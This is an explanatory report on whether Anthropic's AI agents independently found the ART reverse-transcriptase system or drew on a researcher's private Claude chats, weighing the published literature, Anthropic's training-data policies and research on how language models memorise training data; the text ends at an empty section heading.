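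Specialists in RTs had further reasons to be interested, because several published systems already connected these enzymes with repeated DNA. GEN describes one that Sam Sternberg's laboratory at Columbia University worked out in 2024, in a bacterium called *Klebsiella*. The RT copies a non-coding RNA repeatedly, producing a long DNA molecule made of many copies of the same 120-letter unit. During a phage attack, the cell uses this DNA as a gene to make a protein that stops the cell's growth, which protects the bacteria around it. Sternberg said his laboratory was "dying to find examples" of the mechanism elsewhere. So at least one well-known group had publicly said it was looking for more RTs with strange repeats, two years before Anthropic's search.

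An RT beside a repeat array had a published precedent. Some CRISPR systems include an RT, which lets the bacterium copy snippets of RNA into DNA and store them in the array. *On the Origin of Reverse Transcriptase-Using CRISPR-Cas Systems* is about these systems.

The published systems compare with ART as follows:

| System | What the RT does | Where the repeats are |
|---|---|---|
| Retrons | Copies part of a non-coding RNA into DNA | No repeat array needed |
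| Columbia system (DRT2) | Copies a non-coding RNA over and over | In the DNA that the RT makes |
| DRT10 | Makes repeated DNA with the help of a non-coding RNA | In the DNA that the RT makes |
| CRISPR systems with an RT | Copies RNA snippets into DNA for storage | In the genome, with *cas* genes nearby |
| ART | Unknown | In the genome, without *cas* genes nearby |

Each component of ART had a published parallel, so a reader of this literature would have had good reason to investigate an RT with a repeat array and no *cas* genes. But none of the published systems is ART, and someone still had to look at the DNA to learn that ART existed and which phages carry it.

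### How much of ART itself was public

The DNA sequences and the enzyme were both public. It is unclear whether Mestre's surveys are among the "previous studies" that Anthropic credits with identifying the RT.

It is also unclear how much of the enzyme's family those studies covered. Yoon and colleagues call ART "a novel family of jumbo-phage RTs", while Anthropic says in its announcement that earlier researchers had identified the underlying RT in a jumbo phage. Both descriptions can be true if biologists had recorded one or a few of these enzymes without recognising a family. In that case, there was less to read about ART's enzyme than "already known" suggests, perhaps only an entry in a long list.

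Amodei's acknowledgement of earlier work at Stanford could narrow the gap further, if anyone knew which work he meant. According to Bot Mutiny, which took the remark from TechCrunch, he said that a team there had found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found". The quoted words do not identify it, and there are at least two plausible candidates:

- **An RT that makes repeated DNA.** Deng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Protein-templated synthesis of dinucleotide repeat DNA by an antiphage reverse transcriptase*, describe an enzyme that makes DNA in which the same two letters alternate. The paper came out in April 2026 from Alex Gao's laboratory at Stanford, so it was recent when Amodei wrote.
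- **CRISPR systems with an RT.** Andrew Fire's laboratory at Stanford did much of the work on these, including the paper on their origin.

If Amodei meant Fire's systems, which have an RT near an array of repeats in the genome, the basic layout of ART would have had a years-old precedent. The system that Deng and colleagues describe resembles ART less closely, because its repeats are in the DNA that the enzyme makes. Amodei may also have meant a third system. Until he or Anthropic names the system, his remark shows only that the company knew of a published relative or lookalike.

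### "Many of us know about these systems"

The most direct testimony that ART was already known comes from Seth Shipman, a bioengineer who works on retrons at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco. "Many of us know about these systems," he told The New York Times, as quoted by Bot Mutiny.

Shipman is in a good position to know, but "these systems" could mean several things. If he meant bacterial and phage RTs that work with non-coding RNAs, he was right, and the published papers already show it. He may instead have meant the full arrangement of RT, partner gene and array, though the quoted sentence mentions neither the array nor the partner gene. That reading would make it a much bigger claim, and it would support Mestre's account that biologists had noticed the arrangement before Claude did.

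Even the bigger claim would not show that Claude could have read about ART anywhere, because knowledge that specialists share but don't publish does not get into a model's training data through the literature. But if several laboratories had noticed the arrangement separately, it can't be very hard to notice, so the agents had a better chance of finding it unaided. Anthropic's biologists also come from this field and could have heard about the arrangement from colleagues before the company began its search, though nobody has reported that they did. If what they heard had started with Mestre's team, his unpublished work would have influenced the finding even if his chats with Claude played no part.

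Feng Zhang's reaction, however, is some evidence that the array was not common knowledge. His laboratory at MIT first identified the family of defensive RTs to which the Columbia system belongs, so he is about as likely as anyone to have known of ART already. He called the link between RTs and repeat arrays "genuinely intriguing", which would be an odd way to describe something that everyone in the field had known for years. But Anthropic chose that quotation for its announcement, and Zhang could have been intrigued by the experiments rather than the arrangement. A clear statement from Shipman about what he knew and when would be stronger evidence.

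### How much the experts steered

The other half of the explanation is direction from Anthropic's own scientists. In the interview Sabah published, Mestre objected that Claude had started with a narrow problem and a prepared dataset.

He is right about the narrow problem. By choosing RTs, the scientists excluded nearly all of the thousands of enzyme families in nature from the search. Their choice also accounts for most of the coincidence, because RTs were a popular subject and two groups were far more likely to both study them than to pick the same enzyme at random. Laboratories at MIT, Columbia and Stanford had all published striking results on RTs within a few years, and Mestre had specialised in them since at least 2020.

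The argument about the dataset is weaker. Anthropic's database consisted of ready-made protein clusters, so someone had already done a great deal of computing. That saved the agents time but did not point them to ART. By Constantin's account, the agents picked the RTs out of the 1.9 billion clusters themselves. A set of RTs that experts had already narrowed down to jumbo phages would have directed them toward ART much more strongly, but Mestre has not said that they had one. His point about the data is a fair objection to the word "autonomous", but it explains little of the overlap.

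The expertise of the people involved may matter more. According to Recul's summary of Hunt's story, Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin told CNN that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. He said such AI systems "are really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field".

Before joining the company, two of Anthropic's authors, Matthew Durrant and Nicholas Perry, were lead authors of a 2024 Nature paper reporting their discovery of "bridge RNAs", which guide an enzyme to the pieces of DNA that it joins together. Non-coding DNA next to the enzyme's gene encodes the bridge RNA. Durrant and Perry would hardly have needed Rodríguez Mestre's unpublished draft to tell them that non-coding DNA beside an enzyme's gene is worth examining, and they would have known how to write a brief directing agents to examine it.

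This shows only that they could have steered the agents to ART. A senior scientist can write a vague prompt, and Anthropic maintains that its scientists only wrote the initial prompt and did the laboratory work. In the announcement, Anthropic also describes a new way of doing biology in which "agents collaborate with humans in every step of the process". That sounds like closer involvement, but it probably describes the group's general ambition rather than this search.

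The company's reply and Finkelstein's criticism conflict less than they appear to. An expert can steer much of the work in an initial prompt by choosing the enzyme, the database and what counts as interesting. After that, the agents might need no help. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told CNN that an agent had taken a broad direction and then used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. Sudre and Finkelstein could both be right, because they are describing different stages of the work.

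### Why two groups might find the same thing

Lucas Harrington, a co-founder of the CRISPR company Mammoth Biosciences, argued in a widely shared post that odd clusters of genes and repeats are often easy to find and hard to explain. The chair and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly later endorsed the post, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota similarly complained to CNN that the results do not give "a mechanistic picture of exactly what's happening".

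Both were criticising Anthropic for calling ART a discovery, but Harrington's point is also relevant to Mestre's suspicion. If odd clusters are easy to find and publication depends mainly on showing what they do, laboratories will accumulate unpublished ones. Mestre's team may have been in that position, with a system it had studied for years but was not ready to publish. The more unpublished clusters laboratories had, the more likely it was that one of the agents' reports would match one.

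Biologists in this field have often reached the same result at about the same time. In 2005, three groups working largely by comparing sequences separately reported that the snippets in CRISPR arrays match the DNA of viruses and other invaders. In 2024, Sternberg's laboratory published its work on the *Klebsiella* system, and Zhang's laboratory published the same basic mechanism. Two groups are far less likely to arrive at such an elaborate mechanism by chance than to notice that an enzyme has repeats beside it. In both cases, researchers were working on a popular problem with similar tools.

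These examples show that such coincidences happen, but not how often, because people remember the races and forget the many systems that only one laboratory ever found. Harrington's point is also limited. Biologists knew of ART's enzyme before Anthropic's search, yet neither Mestre nor Shipman has pointed to a paper that describes the array beside it. Either hardly anyone had looked, which would make the match with Mestre's team more surprising, or people had looked and not thought the array worth publishing, which would make the match less surprising.

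### Does it explain everything about the overlap?

"It is essentially the same finding," Mestre told CNN, as quoted by Recul. Even if he is right about the genes and the viruses, the match is no reason to think that Claude got the system from him. Everyone who downloads a phage's sequence gets the same sequence, so two groups that independently noticed the array in public data would report the same genes in the same viruses, with the same repeats beside them.

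The overlap would count against the public-knowledge explanation only if it included something that nobody could work out from public data, such as an unpublished laboratory result. Shared mistakes or arbitrary choices, such as a mislabelled gene or an unusual decision about where each repeat begins, would be even stronger evidence, because two independent groups would rarely make the same ones.

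Nobody has reported a detail in Anthropic's announcement that could only have come from Rodríguez Mestre's unpublished data. Everything the company has announced about ART could have come from public sequences, published data and its own laboratory. It did not report a confirmed function for the enzyme, the kind of result it might have obtained from a team that had started earlier.

No one has reported a telltale detail, such as a shared mistake or an unpublished result, that would link Anthropic's finding to Mestre's data. This is only limited evidence against influence, because Mestre's drafts are private and hardly anyone has been able to check. The preprint posted to bioRxiv on 11 October does not help, since Recul's description of it matches Anthropic's own survey of 1.9 billion clusters. Mestre can compare his notes with what Anthropic has published, and he would have every reason to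 mention such a detail if he found one. He has spoken only of the same genes and viruses, which mildly favors Anthropic.

A faint influence through training might leave no such detail and no trace in the agents' logs. Public knowledge and expert direction can therefore account for all of the known overlap, but this does not rule out that Rodríguez Mestre's material contributed.

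## Whether Anthropic's rules allowed training on his conversations

Mestre's main worry is that Anthropic trained a model on his chats. Whether the company's rules allowed this depends on his account type, whether one privacy switch was on, and when the chats took place. His account type and privacy setting are not publicly known. If he had a personal account with the switch on, the rules allowed training from late August 2025 at the earliest. His team says it knew about the repeats by about then.

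### The old rule

Before then, Anthropic did not train on ordinary chats unless the user opted in. In an early version of its *Privacy Policy*, the company promised not to train on users' "Inputs or Outputs" unless the chat was under safety review, the user had reported it to the company (by rating a reply, for example), or the user had explicitly agreed to training. Inputs are whatever a user gives Claude, including files, and Outputs are what Claude produces in reply.

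The old rule covered about two of Mestre's three years with Claude. Training on his chats from that period would have broken Anthropic's policy unless one of the exceptions applied.

As of July 2024, Anthropic kept data connected with feedback for ten years, so any chat that Mestre rated that summer could still have been in storage when the company trained Mythos 5.

### What changed in 2025

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, changed the rule. It applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans for individuals, and to Claude Code used through those plans. Anthropic would now ask these users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. New users would choose when they signed up. Existing users would see a pop-up window and have until 8 October to decide. After that date, they would have to choose before they could continue using Claude.

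Anthropic presented this as a choice for users, but Field reported in The Verge article *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* that the switch was already set to "On". Anyone who accepted the new terms without changing the switch therefore allowed training. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, described the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Mestre may have accepted the default, like many other people, or he may have switched training off to protect his unpublished results.

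The new terms took effect for each user when that user accepted them, so Anthropic could have gained this permission from Mestre no earlier than 28 August 2025. The terms covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Earlier messages in a resumed chat may also be covered, because the data that Anthropic may use includes "the entire related conversation", according to *Is my data used for model training?*, Anthropic's help page for personal accounts. If Mestre had started a chat about a thesis chapter in July 2025 and added one line in November, the July messages would probably have become available for training.

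Anthropic also extended how long it keeps chats. It keeps them for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not.

Which rule applied depends partly on when Mestre's team first noticed the repeats. If they noticed them in the summer of 2025, for example, nearly everything useful he could have told Claude came after Anthropic had begun asking for permission to train on chats. If they noticed them much earlier, he may have told Claude about them while the old rule still protected him.

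### Revisions since then

Anthropic lists three later revisions in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, none of which changed the basic rule:

- **8 October 2025:** The company moved the start date of the new policy from 28 September to 8 October and clarified how it communicates with users.
- **12 January 2026:** It added a link to a policy on health data and reorganised its regional notices.
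- **8 July 2026:** It added details about longer tasks, connected apps, identity checks and research studies.

ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, compared the January and July versions of Anthropic's terms line by line. Both versions let Anthropic train on a user's Inputs and Outputs "unless you opt out through your account settings", and the wording around that phrase barely changed.

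The July revision adds language about connected apps, which could affect material from Mestre's Google Drive and Slack. But the revision took effect only eleven weeks before Anthropic announced ART. That left very little time to train a model on a new chat and then have it carry out the search, so the earlier rules matter more.

### Ratings, safety flags and deleted chats

Even if a user refuses training, Anthropic may train on a conversation if the user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under a reply. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years. Mestre could easily have rated a helpful answer about jumbotrons and forgotten, but he has not said whether he ever used the buttons.

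Safety review is the other exception. Anthropic may use conversations that its systems flag as possible violations of its usage policy, even if the user has refused training. Chats about viral DNA could conceivably trigger a filter meant for dangerous biology, although phages infect bacteria, not people. On its help page, Anthropic says it uses flagged chats to get better at detecting violations and to train models for its own safety staff. Its privacy policy also mentions AI safety research. Using a flagged chat to teach Mythos 5 biology would not easily fit either description.

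Anthropic also keeps some chats to detect and investigate misuse, which is separate from training on them. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps flagged chats for up to two years and the associated safety scores for up to seven. If Anthropic still had one of Mestre's chats from 2025, that would not show that anyone had put it in a training dataset.

Incognito chats have the strongest protection on personal accounts, because Anthropic does not use them to improve Claude even when the user has the training setting on. Deleting an ordinary chat also keeps it out of future training, and Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. But DeleteMe, a privacy company, notes that deletion does not remove a chat from a training run that has already started.

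### Would removing his name have helped?

Before training on a chat, Anthropic unlinks it from the user's ID, such as an email address. It also uses tools to "filter or obfuscate sensitive data", according to its *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

These steps protect people's privacy, but they would do little to protect an unpublished discovery. Suppose Mestre had written that a certain phage enzyme always has repeats beside it. The sentence would be just as useful for training a model without his name and email address. A filter for phone numbers or medical details would not be designed to remove it, and an automated tool could not easily distinguish an unpublished observation about phages from one in a textbook.

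Removing the link to Mestre's account could also make it harder to find out whether his conversations were used in training. Anthropic might not be able to list the training documents that came from his account, in which case someone would have to search the training data for distinctive text, such as the word "jumbotron".

The privacy policy also says, in general terms, that Anthropic may train models on personal data in "aggregated or de-identified form". This probably does not allow the company to train on the chats of users who opted out, even with their names removed. The same policy specifically lets users opt out of training on their Inputs and Outputs, and that choice would have almost no effect if Anthropic could bypass it by removing identifying details.

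### University, business and API accounts

The 2025 change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Education, or the API, which programmers use to send requests to Claude from their own software. Under these services' commercial terms, Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services", as quoted in MPG One's *Does Anthropic train on your data?*

The commercial rules also have exceptions. Anthropic says in the commercial version of *Is my data used for model training?* that it may train on chats that customers report through the feedback buttons or otherwise choose to share. *About the Development Partner Program* describes a scheme that organisations can join to let Anthropic train on their Claude Code sessions. There is no report that the University of Copenhagen joined, but if it had, Mestre's coding sessions could have become available without any decision of his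 own.

The rules for personal accounts apply to a Pro subscription bought with a university email address, even if the university pays for it. Since July 2026, Anthropic's policy has said that such an account "may be linked to the organization's enterprise account", if there is one. The private account that Mestre mentioned was probably a personal plan, but he may have used more than one kind of account.

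Mestre's own settings would not be enough to show that the rules protected the team's work, because each of his colleagues could have had a separate account. He might have turned training off while a colleague editing the same manuscript left it on.

### Pasted text and connected files

Anthropic's rules treat what Mestre typed into his chats differently from what Claude could reach through his connectors.

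If Rodríguez Mestre pastes text into a chat, such as a paragraph from a draft about jumbotrons, it becomes part of the conversation, and Anthropic may train on it if he has allowed training. If he instead asks Claude to open the draft from his Google Drive through the connector, Anthropic excludes the file's "raw content" from training, according to its help page. The page already had the same wording in November 2025, so the exclusion covered most of the relevant period.

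This protection may not cover what Claude writes about a file. After reading the file, Claude might reply that the draft argues that the repeats and the RT belong to one system. That reply is part of the conversation, which Anthropic may use, rather than raw file content. The help page does not address this case. If such replies are eligible for training, the draft's key claim could enter the training data even though the draft itself, read through a connector, is excluded.

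The July 2026 privacy policy makes the rules less clear. Under the new wording, anything Claude retrieves from a connected service "becomes part of your Inputs", and Anthropic may train on Inputs unless the user opts out. Read literally, this would allow training on connector content, which the help page still excluded in August. Anthropic probably follows the help page, since it addresses this exact question and the policy is a broad legal document. Still, scientists should not have to guess which one applies before deciding whether to connect unpublished data.

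Uploaded files count as Inputs, so a draft that Mestre attached to a chat would generally have the same status as text he typed.

### Which of his chats could Anthropic have used?

| Conversation | Did the rules permit training? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Personal account with training allowed, in a chat he started or resumed after accepting the 2025 terms | Yes | The chat was incognito, he deleted it before training began, or the material was raw connector content |
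| Personal account with training refused | No | He rated a reply, or Anthropic flagged the chat (mainly for safety uses) |
| University account under the commercial terms | No | He rated a reply, or the university chose to share its data |
| Personal account, in a chat from before the change that he never resumed | No | He had opted in, he rated a reply, or Anthropic flagged the chat (mainly for safety uses) |

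Different chats could belong in different rows. Mestre might have drafted his dissertation on a personal plan, for example, and run his code through a university account.

He could clear up much of this himself. He presumably knows which plans he paid for, and he can look up his current training setting, though it may differ from the one he had in late 2025 because users can change it at any time. He could also ask Anthropic for a copy of his personal data. Under European data protection law, the company normally has a month to respond, or up to three for a complex request. The reply might show what Anthropic had stored about him, but not necessarily what it had trained on.

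Permission to train is not evidence that training happened. It covers everyone who left the switch on and doesn't show which chats Anthropic selected, if any. If Mestre's chats belong in the first row, his suspicion requires only that Anthropic trained on them, as its rules allowed, and then wrongly denied it. If they belong in the other rows and no exception applies, Anthropic must also have broken its own rules, deliberately or by mistake, which is considerably less likely.

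### How the policy fits with the denial

Anthropic's statement that it did not train Claude on any user transcripts sounds strange given these rules. The company had spent the previous year asking people for permission to train on their transcripts, and it lists chats and coding sessions as possible training data. The statement could still be consistent with the policy in several ways.

Anthropic may have obtained the permission without using it for any Claude model. Companies often secure rights to data before deciding what to do with them. If so, Mestre's chats had no influence through training, whatever his settings were. But Anthropic announced the change thirteen months before the denial, which is a long time to leave such data unused. In its privacy policy, Anthropic also uses stronger wording for rated and flagged chats, which it "will use" for model improvement. The denial could still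 be literally true if those chats went only into safety models that the company does not call Claude.

The statement more naturally refers to Mythos 5, in which case user chats might still have helped to train other Claude models. Mestre could then be right that his information went into some later model but wrong that it went into the one that found ART. It would be a little surprising if Anthropic left user chats out of Mythos 5, since it had said such data would help future models with "coding, analysis, and reasoning". But it may have had practical reasons, such as the time needed to filter the data.

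The denial might also cover only the first stage of training, or only complete conversations. In either case, Mestre's suspicion could still be correct. User chats might be most useful to a company in later stages of training, since a thumbs-down, for instance, shows which answer a user disliked. If "transcripts" is meant narrowly, the denial might not cover text that Anthropic had filtered and separated from the user's ID.

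Anthropic's rules use the terms "chats and coding sessions" and "Inputs and Outputs", so it is hard to match "transcripts" to a category in the policy. Anadolu Ajansı translated the statement into Turkish as a denial that Claude had trained on users' *input*, which would also cover attached files. That translation shows how one newsroom understood the statement, but Anthropic's English wording is the one to rely on.

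The reading about Mythos 5 seems the most likely, because it fits the context and does not give an ordinary word an odd meaning. If it is right, his conversations could not have influenced the ART finding through training, except indirectly through another model. Readings under which they could have are possible, but they would make the statement badly misleading, and nothing in the policy particularly supports them.

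### What Mestre would change

In his interview with Anadolu, which Sabah published, Mestre proposed ways for AI companies to keep unpublished papers out of training. He wants companies to use explicit consent instead of vague defaults, set transparent rules on how long they keep data, and clearly separate what a model reads during a session from what it trains on. He also wants researchers to be able to control and audit which connected services an agent can reach.

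Anthropic's rules only partly meet the standard of explicit consent. Since October 2025, personal users have had to choose whether to allow training on their conversations. But the setting is on by default, which is a weak form of explicit consent, especially for someone who clicks through a pop-up to ask a question. Anthropic describes training on its help page as something users "choose to allow" and in its privacy policy as something they must opt out of. The policy also lists "legitimate interests", a legal ground in Europe that does not depend on consent, among its grounds for using people's data in training. The rules for commercial customers are much closer to what Mestre wants, because Anthropic does not train on their data by default.

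Anthropic publishes its retention periods and the main exceptions, though they are spread across several pages. A researcher cannot tell from these rules whether a particular chat was used to train a particular model.

If a personal user allows training, Anthropic can later train on their conversations, which is what Mestre objects to. Anthropic mostly keeps incognito chats and conversations from commercial accounts out of training. It also excludes connector content, but how much this protects a file depends on how Anthropic treats replies that repeat what the file contained.

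The rules fall furthest short on auditing. Users can disconnect a service, and according to the July 2026 policy, some connections give Claude continuing access until they do. The policy does not offer users a record of every file and message Claude opened. In September, such a record would have shown Mestre whether Claude had read the jumbotron drafts in his Google Drive or only had access to them.

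## Whether a model trained on his work would have retained it

Suppose Anthropic did train Mythos 5 on Mestre's conversations, whether or not its rules allowed this. His observation about the repeats could have influenced the finding only if it remained in the training data after cleaning, the model retained it, and an agent that nobody had told to look for repeats acted on it.

Cleaning is probably the smallest of these obstacles, since removing personal details would leave the observation intact. Companies also filter out low-quality text, which might exclude a debugging session full of error messages but probably not a polished thesis chapter. They commonly remove near-duplicates as well. That could matter more, because someone who asks Claude to edit a chapter may paste it in several times, and repetition is a large part of why models memorize text.

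### How a model memorises

Suppose a model is being trained on a document that includes the words "beside this reverse transcriptase lies a long array of repeats". After "a long", the model might give "array" a one in 500 chance of coming next. Training then adjusts the weights very slightly to make "array" more likely after those words. The next documents are about mortgages or football, and training on them partly undoes that adjustment.

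If the model sees the sentence once, the trace usually fades. If it sees the sentence fifty times, the adjustments can build up faster than other text wears them away. The position in the training run matters as well. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, planted passages, biographies and chats in the training data of several models, repeating some of them up to 256 times. When they planted the texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model had not retained them. When they used only the last quarter, it retained more than if they had spread the texts evenly. (The date of a chat does not determine its position, since companies generally shuffle much of their data.)

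Distinctive text is easier for a model to memorise because little other training text changes the same weights in a different direction. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted several kinds of string in the training data of a model with 1.5 billion weights. The model memorised strings containing rare tokens most easily. The researchers' measure of how much such a string leaked doubled when the string appeared 16 times instead of once.

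Mestre's nickname for the system, "Jumbotron", is moderately distinctive. It is a familiar word for a giant stadium screen, but people rarely use it alongside "phage". The observation itself can be described in the field's ordinary vocabulary.

### How many times a model must see a fact

Researchers often test what a model retains by using invented facts, which it cannot have learned elsewhere. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, made up 20,000 people, gave each six facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed their biographies into web text to make a corpus of a billion tokens. Some people appeared once and others as many as 256 times. A model with about 40 million parameters rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 exposures.

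In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters needed even more repetition. Their scores on multiple-choice questions about invented facts rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000. The two experiments used different facts and tests, so the gap between them is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

These models are tiny by current standards, and larger ones generally need fewer repetitions. Bordt and Pawelczyk also added test questions and their correct answers to the training data. Four repetitions raised their model's accuracy on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 repetitions raised it by 19. An earlier experiment, in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), found that a single exposure could add as much as three points. Even a three-point gain means that the exposure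 made no difference to the answer for the great majority of questions.

*LMEnt* (2025) has the result most favorable to Mestre's suspicion. It tested a one-billion-parameter model at intervals during training on real text to see which facts the model had learned or lost. Between checks, the model learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared one to ten times and lost about 5% of those that had appeared more than a thousand times, so frequency alone didn't determine what it retained. The 8% is probably too high for an unpublished discovery, since the model may have seen some of those facts earlier in training, and others are easy to guess (a person's name often suggests their country).

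A model would therefore have been unlikely to retain the repeats from a single mention in one chat, but more likely to if they came up dozens of times over several months, in successive drafts of the same chapter. Mestre could count the mentions in his chat history.

### One user's chats in ten trillion tokens

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose Mestre's chats came to a million tokens, which is about nine novels, and that the whole training corpus had ten trillion:

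1,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000,000,000 = 1 ÷ 10,000,000

His chats would make up one part in ten million. Most of them would be about code, formatting and other doctoral work. If 1% dealt with the repeats, that would be 10,000 tokens, or one part in a billion.

Wei and colleagues trained models on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens with the same planted texts. The models trained on the larger corpus retained those texts less well, and Wei and colleagues concluded that the risk depends on how often a text appears relative to the size of the corpus. The planted texts averaged about 100 tokens, so a single copy made up roughly a billionth of the smaller corpus, the same share as Mestre's 10,000 tokens in the illustration. On a few tests, one copy raised the model's accuracy slightly. The model reached near-perfect recall of personal details at 16 copies, but only when the prompt included most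 of the biography.

The comparison is rough because ten trillion tokens is 20 times their larger corpus, and their biggest model had 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than Mythos 5. A model is less likely to retain a given text from a larger corpus, but their 8-billion-parameter model retained texts after fewer repetitions than their smaller one did. It is unclear which effect would be larger at the scale of Mythos 5.

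A model's storage is also limited. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-type models can hold about 3.6 bits of information per parameter, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4 bits. An imaginary model with a trillion parameters could then hold 3.6 trillion bits, or about a third of a bit for each token in the illustration. Storing ordinary text word for word takes considerably more. Morris and colleagues found that models memorise until they are full, then retain less of individual texts and more of the patterns those texts share.

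A large model would still have room for Mestre's observation. Storing the fact that a certain family of enzymes has repeats beside it might take about a hundred bits, a tiny fraction of the model's capacity. But very few of the adjustments during training would push the model to store it.

Commercial models do retain long passages of some texts. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) got an older Claude model to reproduce a few well-known books almost whole, although most of their experiments recovered a tenth of a book or less. But famous books are copied and quoted widely online, unlike a draft on one private account. A model would be most likely to retain such a draft if its text was repeated within the account and its wording was unusual.

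### Reciting a sentence and knowing a fact

The agents needed to be able to recall the fact when they were looking at DNA, but they didn't need Mestre's exact wording.

A model can retain something from its training data without being able to recall or use it when asked. Wei and colleagues trained a model on biographies of invented people, and it recalled details far less often when prompted with only a name than when given most of the biography. They also put some multiple-choice reasoning questions in the training data, then asked the same questions in fill-in-the-blank form. The model did worse on these than on questions it had never seen, so it had evidently memorised something about them, but not in a way that helped it answer them in the new form.

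Varied wording helps retention. Wei and colleagues trained another model on paraphrases of the biographies instead of exact copies, and at high levels of repetition the larger version was better at recalling details from a name alone. This is a point in favour of Mestre's suspicion, because people writing a thesis restate their main finding in different words in the abstract, figure captions, code comments and questions about why a figure won't render. A filter for near-duplicates would also miss much of this restatement. Still, a model may memorise one fact from a document and not another, so it could have retained something of his chapter without the repeats.

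A word-for-word match also doesn't prove that a model was trained on that exact text. Bordt and Pawelczyk's model completed 74% of one set of sequences word for word, although none of them appeared verbatim in its training data.

### What each stage of training could pass on

Most of these experiments concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. If Anthropic had included Mestre's chats in the pretraining data, the model would have learned to predict his own words, which is the most direct way for the chats' content to enter the weights.

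Companies then usually fine-tune the model on sample conversations, and they often train it to predict only the assistant's replies. In that case Mestre's pasted chapter would be part of the model's input, but the model would not be trained to reproduce it. It would still be trained on Claude's reply, which could reveal the finding, for instance by praising the observation that the enzyme has repeats beside it. Fine-tuning also comes late and uses much less data than pretraining. A million tokens would be a thousandth of a billion-token set, though a company would be unlikely to take that much from one user. Wei and colleagues note that memorisation works differently in fine-tuning, so the exposure counts from pretraining may not apply.

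Another possible use is as preference data, which records somebody's choice between two replies or their click on a thumbs-up. The company can train a separate model to predict these judgements, then use its scores to train Claude. A choice between two replies conveys at most one bit of information. From Mestre's choices, the model might learn that biologists prefer short abstracts, for example, but it would have difficulty learning phage biology. Some methods make the preferred reply more likely without using a separate model, which allows Claude to learn more of that reply's content.

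A company might use Mestre's messages as prompts in reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Because this doesn't train the model to predict his messages, it might retain much less of his text than it would if it did. But if he had asked what to do next about an enzyme with strange repeats, the best answers would probably discuss the repeats, and training would make such answers more likely after similar prompts. The model might then examine the DNA around an enzyme slightly more often.

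### From retaining the fact to acting on it

Even if the model's weights did contain the observation in usable form, something in the agent's session would have had to elicit it. In their brief, the scientists asked for new RT systems and, according to the published accounts, did not mention repeats or Mestre's nickname.

The model would have had few cues for recalling Mestre's work. His chats presumably described the finding in English and connected it with particular phages and gene names, while the agent had an unusual RT and a DNA sequence from a database. In Wei and colleagues' tests, recall dropped as the prompt gave fewer details, and "an unusual RT" gives very few. A rare label, such as a phage's database identifier, could have worked better if it appeared both in his chats and in the agent's files, but nobody has reported that one did.

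An agent that clearly remembered the finding could also have gone straight to it by searching for arrays next to RTs from the start. By Constantin's account, the agents came across ART in a side investigation, after putting their effort into scoring partner genes. That is what one would expect if the model remembered Mestre's work weakly or not at all.

### A tilt that leaves no quotable trace

It is harder to rule out that training on Mestre's chats made Mythos 5 slightly more likely to pick out repeats near an RT as interesting, even if it could not state anything from them. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found a similar kind of effect in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained language models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, many of them strange or false. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model was more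 likely to describe sand, human skin and polluted water as vermilion, though these had nothing to do with joy. The researchers call this priming. It happened mainly when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and it was much weaker when the prompt was about a different theme, such as jobs or countries.

Part of this applies to Mestre's case. A search for RTs has the same theme as his chats, so any priming would have affected that search. It is less clear that his observation would have been improbable enough to the model to cause priming. Mythos 5's training data presumably covered CRISPR systems that include an RT, and a model trained on that material might not assign such a low probability to an array beside an RT.

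Sun and colleagues' text also had far more influence on training than one chapter would have in a large model. Companies train large models on batches of millions of tokens, while Sun and colleagues put their text into batches of only eight samples, for 20 to 40 batches in a row. They then measured which word the model produced next in a short sentence, which is very different from an agent deciding that a stretch of DNA deserves a report.

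Bordt and Pawelczyk found a broader effect, in which training data improved a skill without the model having to recite any of it. They replaced 0.09% of their training data with invented maths problems, and the model became better at problems of that type, including some harder than any it had trained on. But 0.09% is 9,000 times the share that Mestre's chats have in the illustration.

Wei and colleagues tested what a model learns from chats. They added dialogues to its training data between people whose assigned personas shaped what they said. The model memorised the dialogues but did hardly better than chance at matching a username to one of ten personas. Given a persona, it chose the right username at most 34% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, and that was with 64 copies of each chat. Models seem to learn only weakly what a conversation implies but doesn't state, even with a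 lot of repetition.

Any bias the model picked up from Mestre's chats would also have added to a much larger one from the CRISPR literature, which runs to tens of thousands of papers.

How much a tilt matters depends on what the agents would have done without it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the public literature gave them a 60% chance of reporting the array and his chats raised this to 60.1%. The chats would have contributed, but they would have made the difference in only about one in 600 of the cases where the agents reported the array. If his chats had instead raised the chance from 1% to 2%, they would have made the difference in half of those cases. That would be a substantial contribution, but it would require a far stronger effect than these experiments give any reason to expect from a few chats in so large a corpus.

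## Whether the agents could have looked his work up

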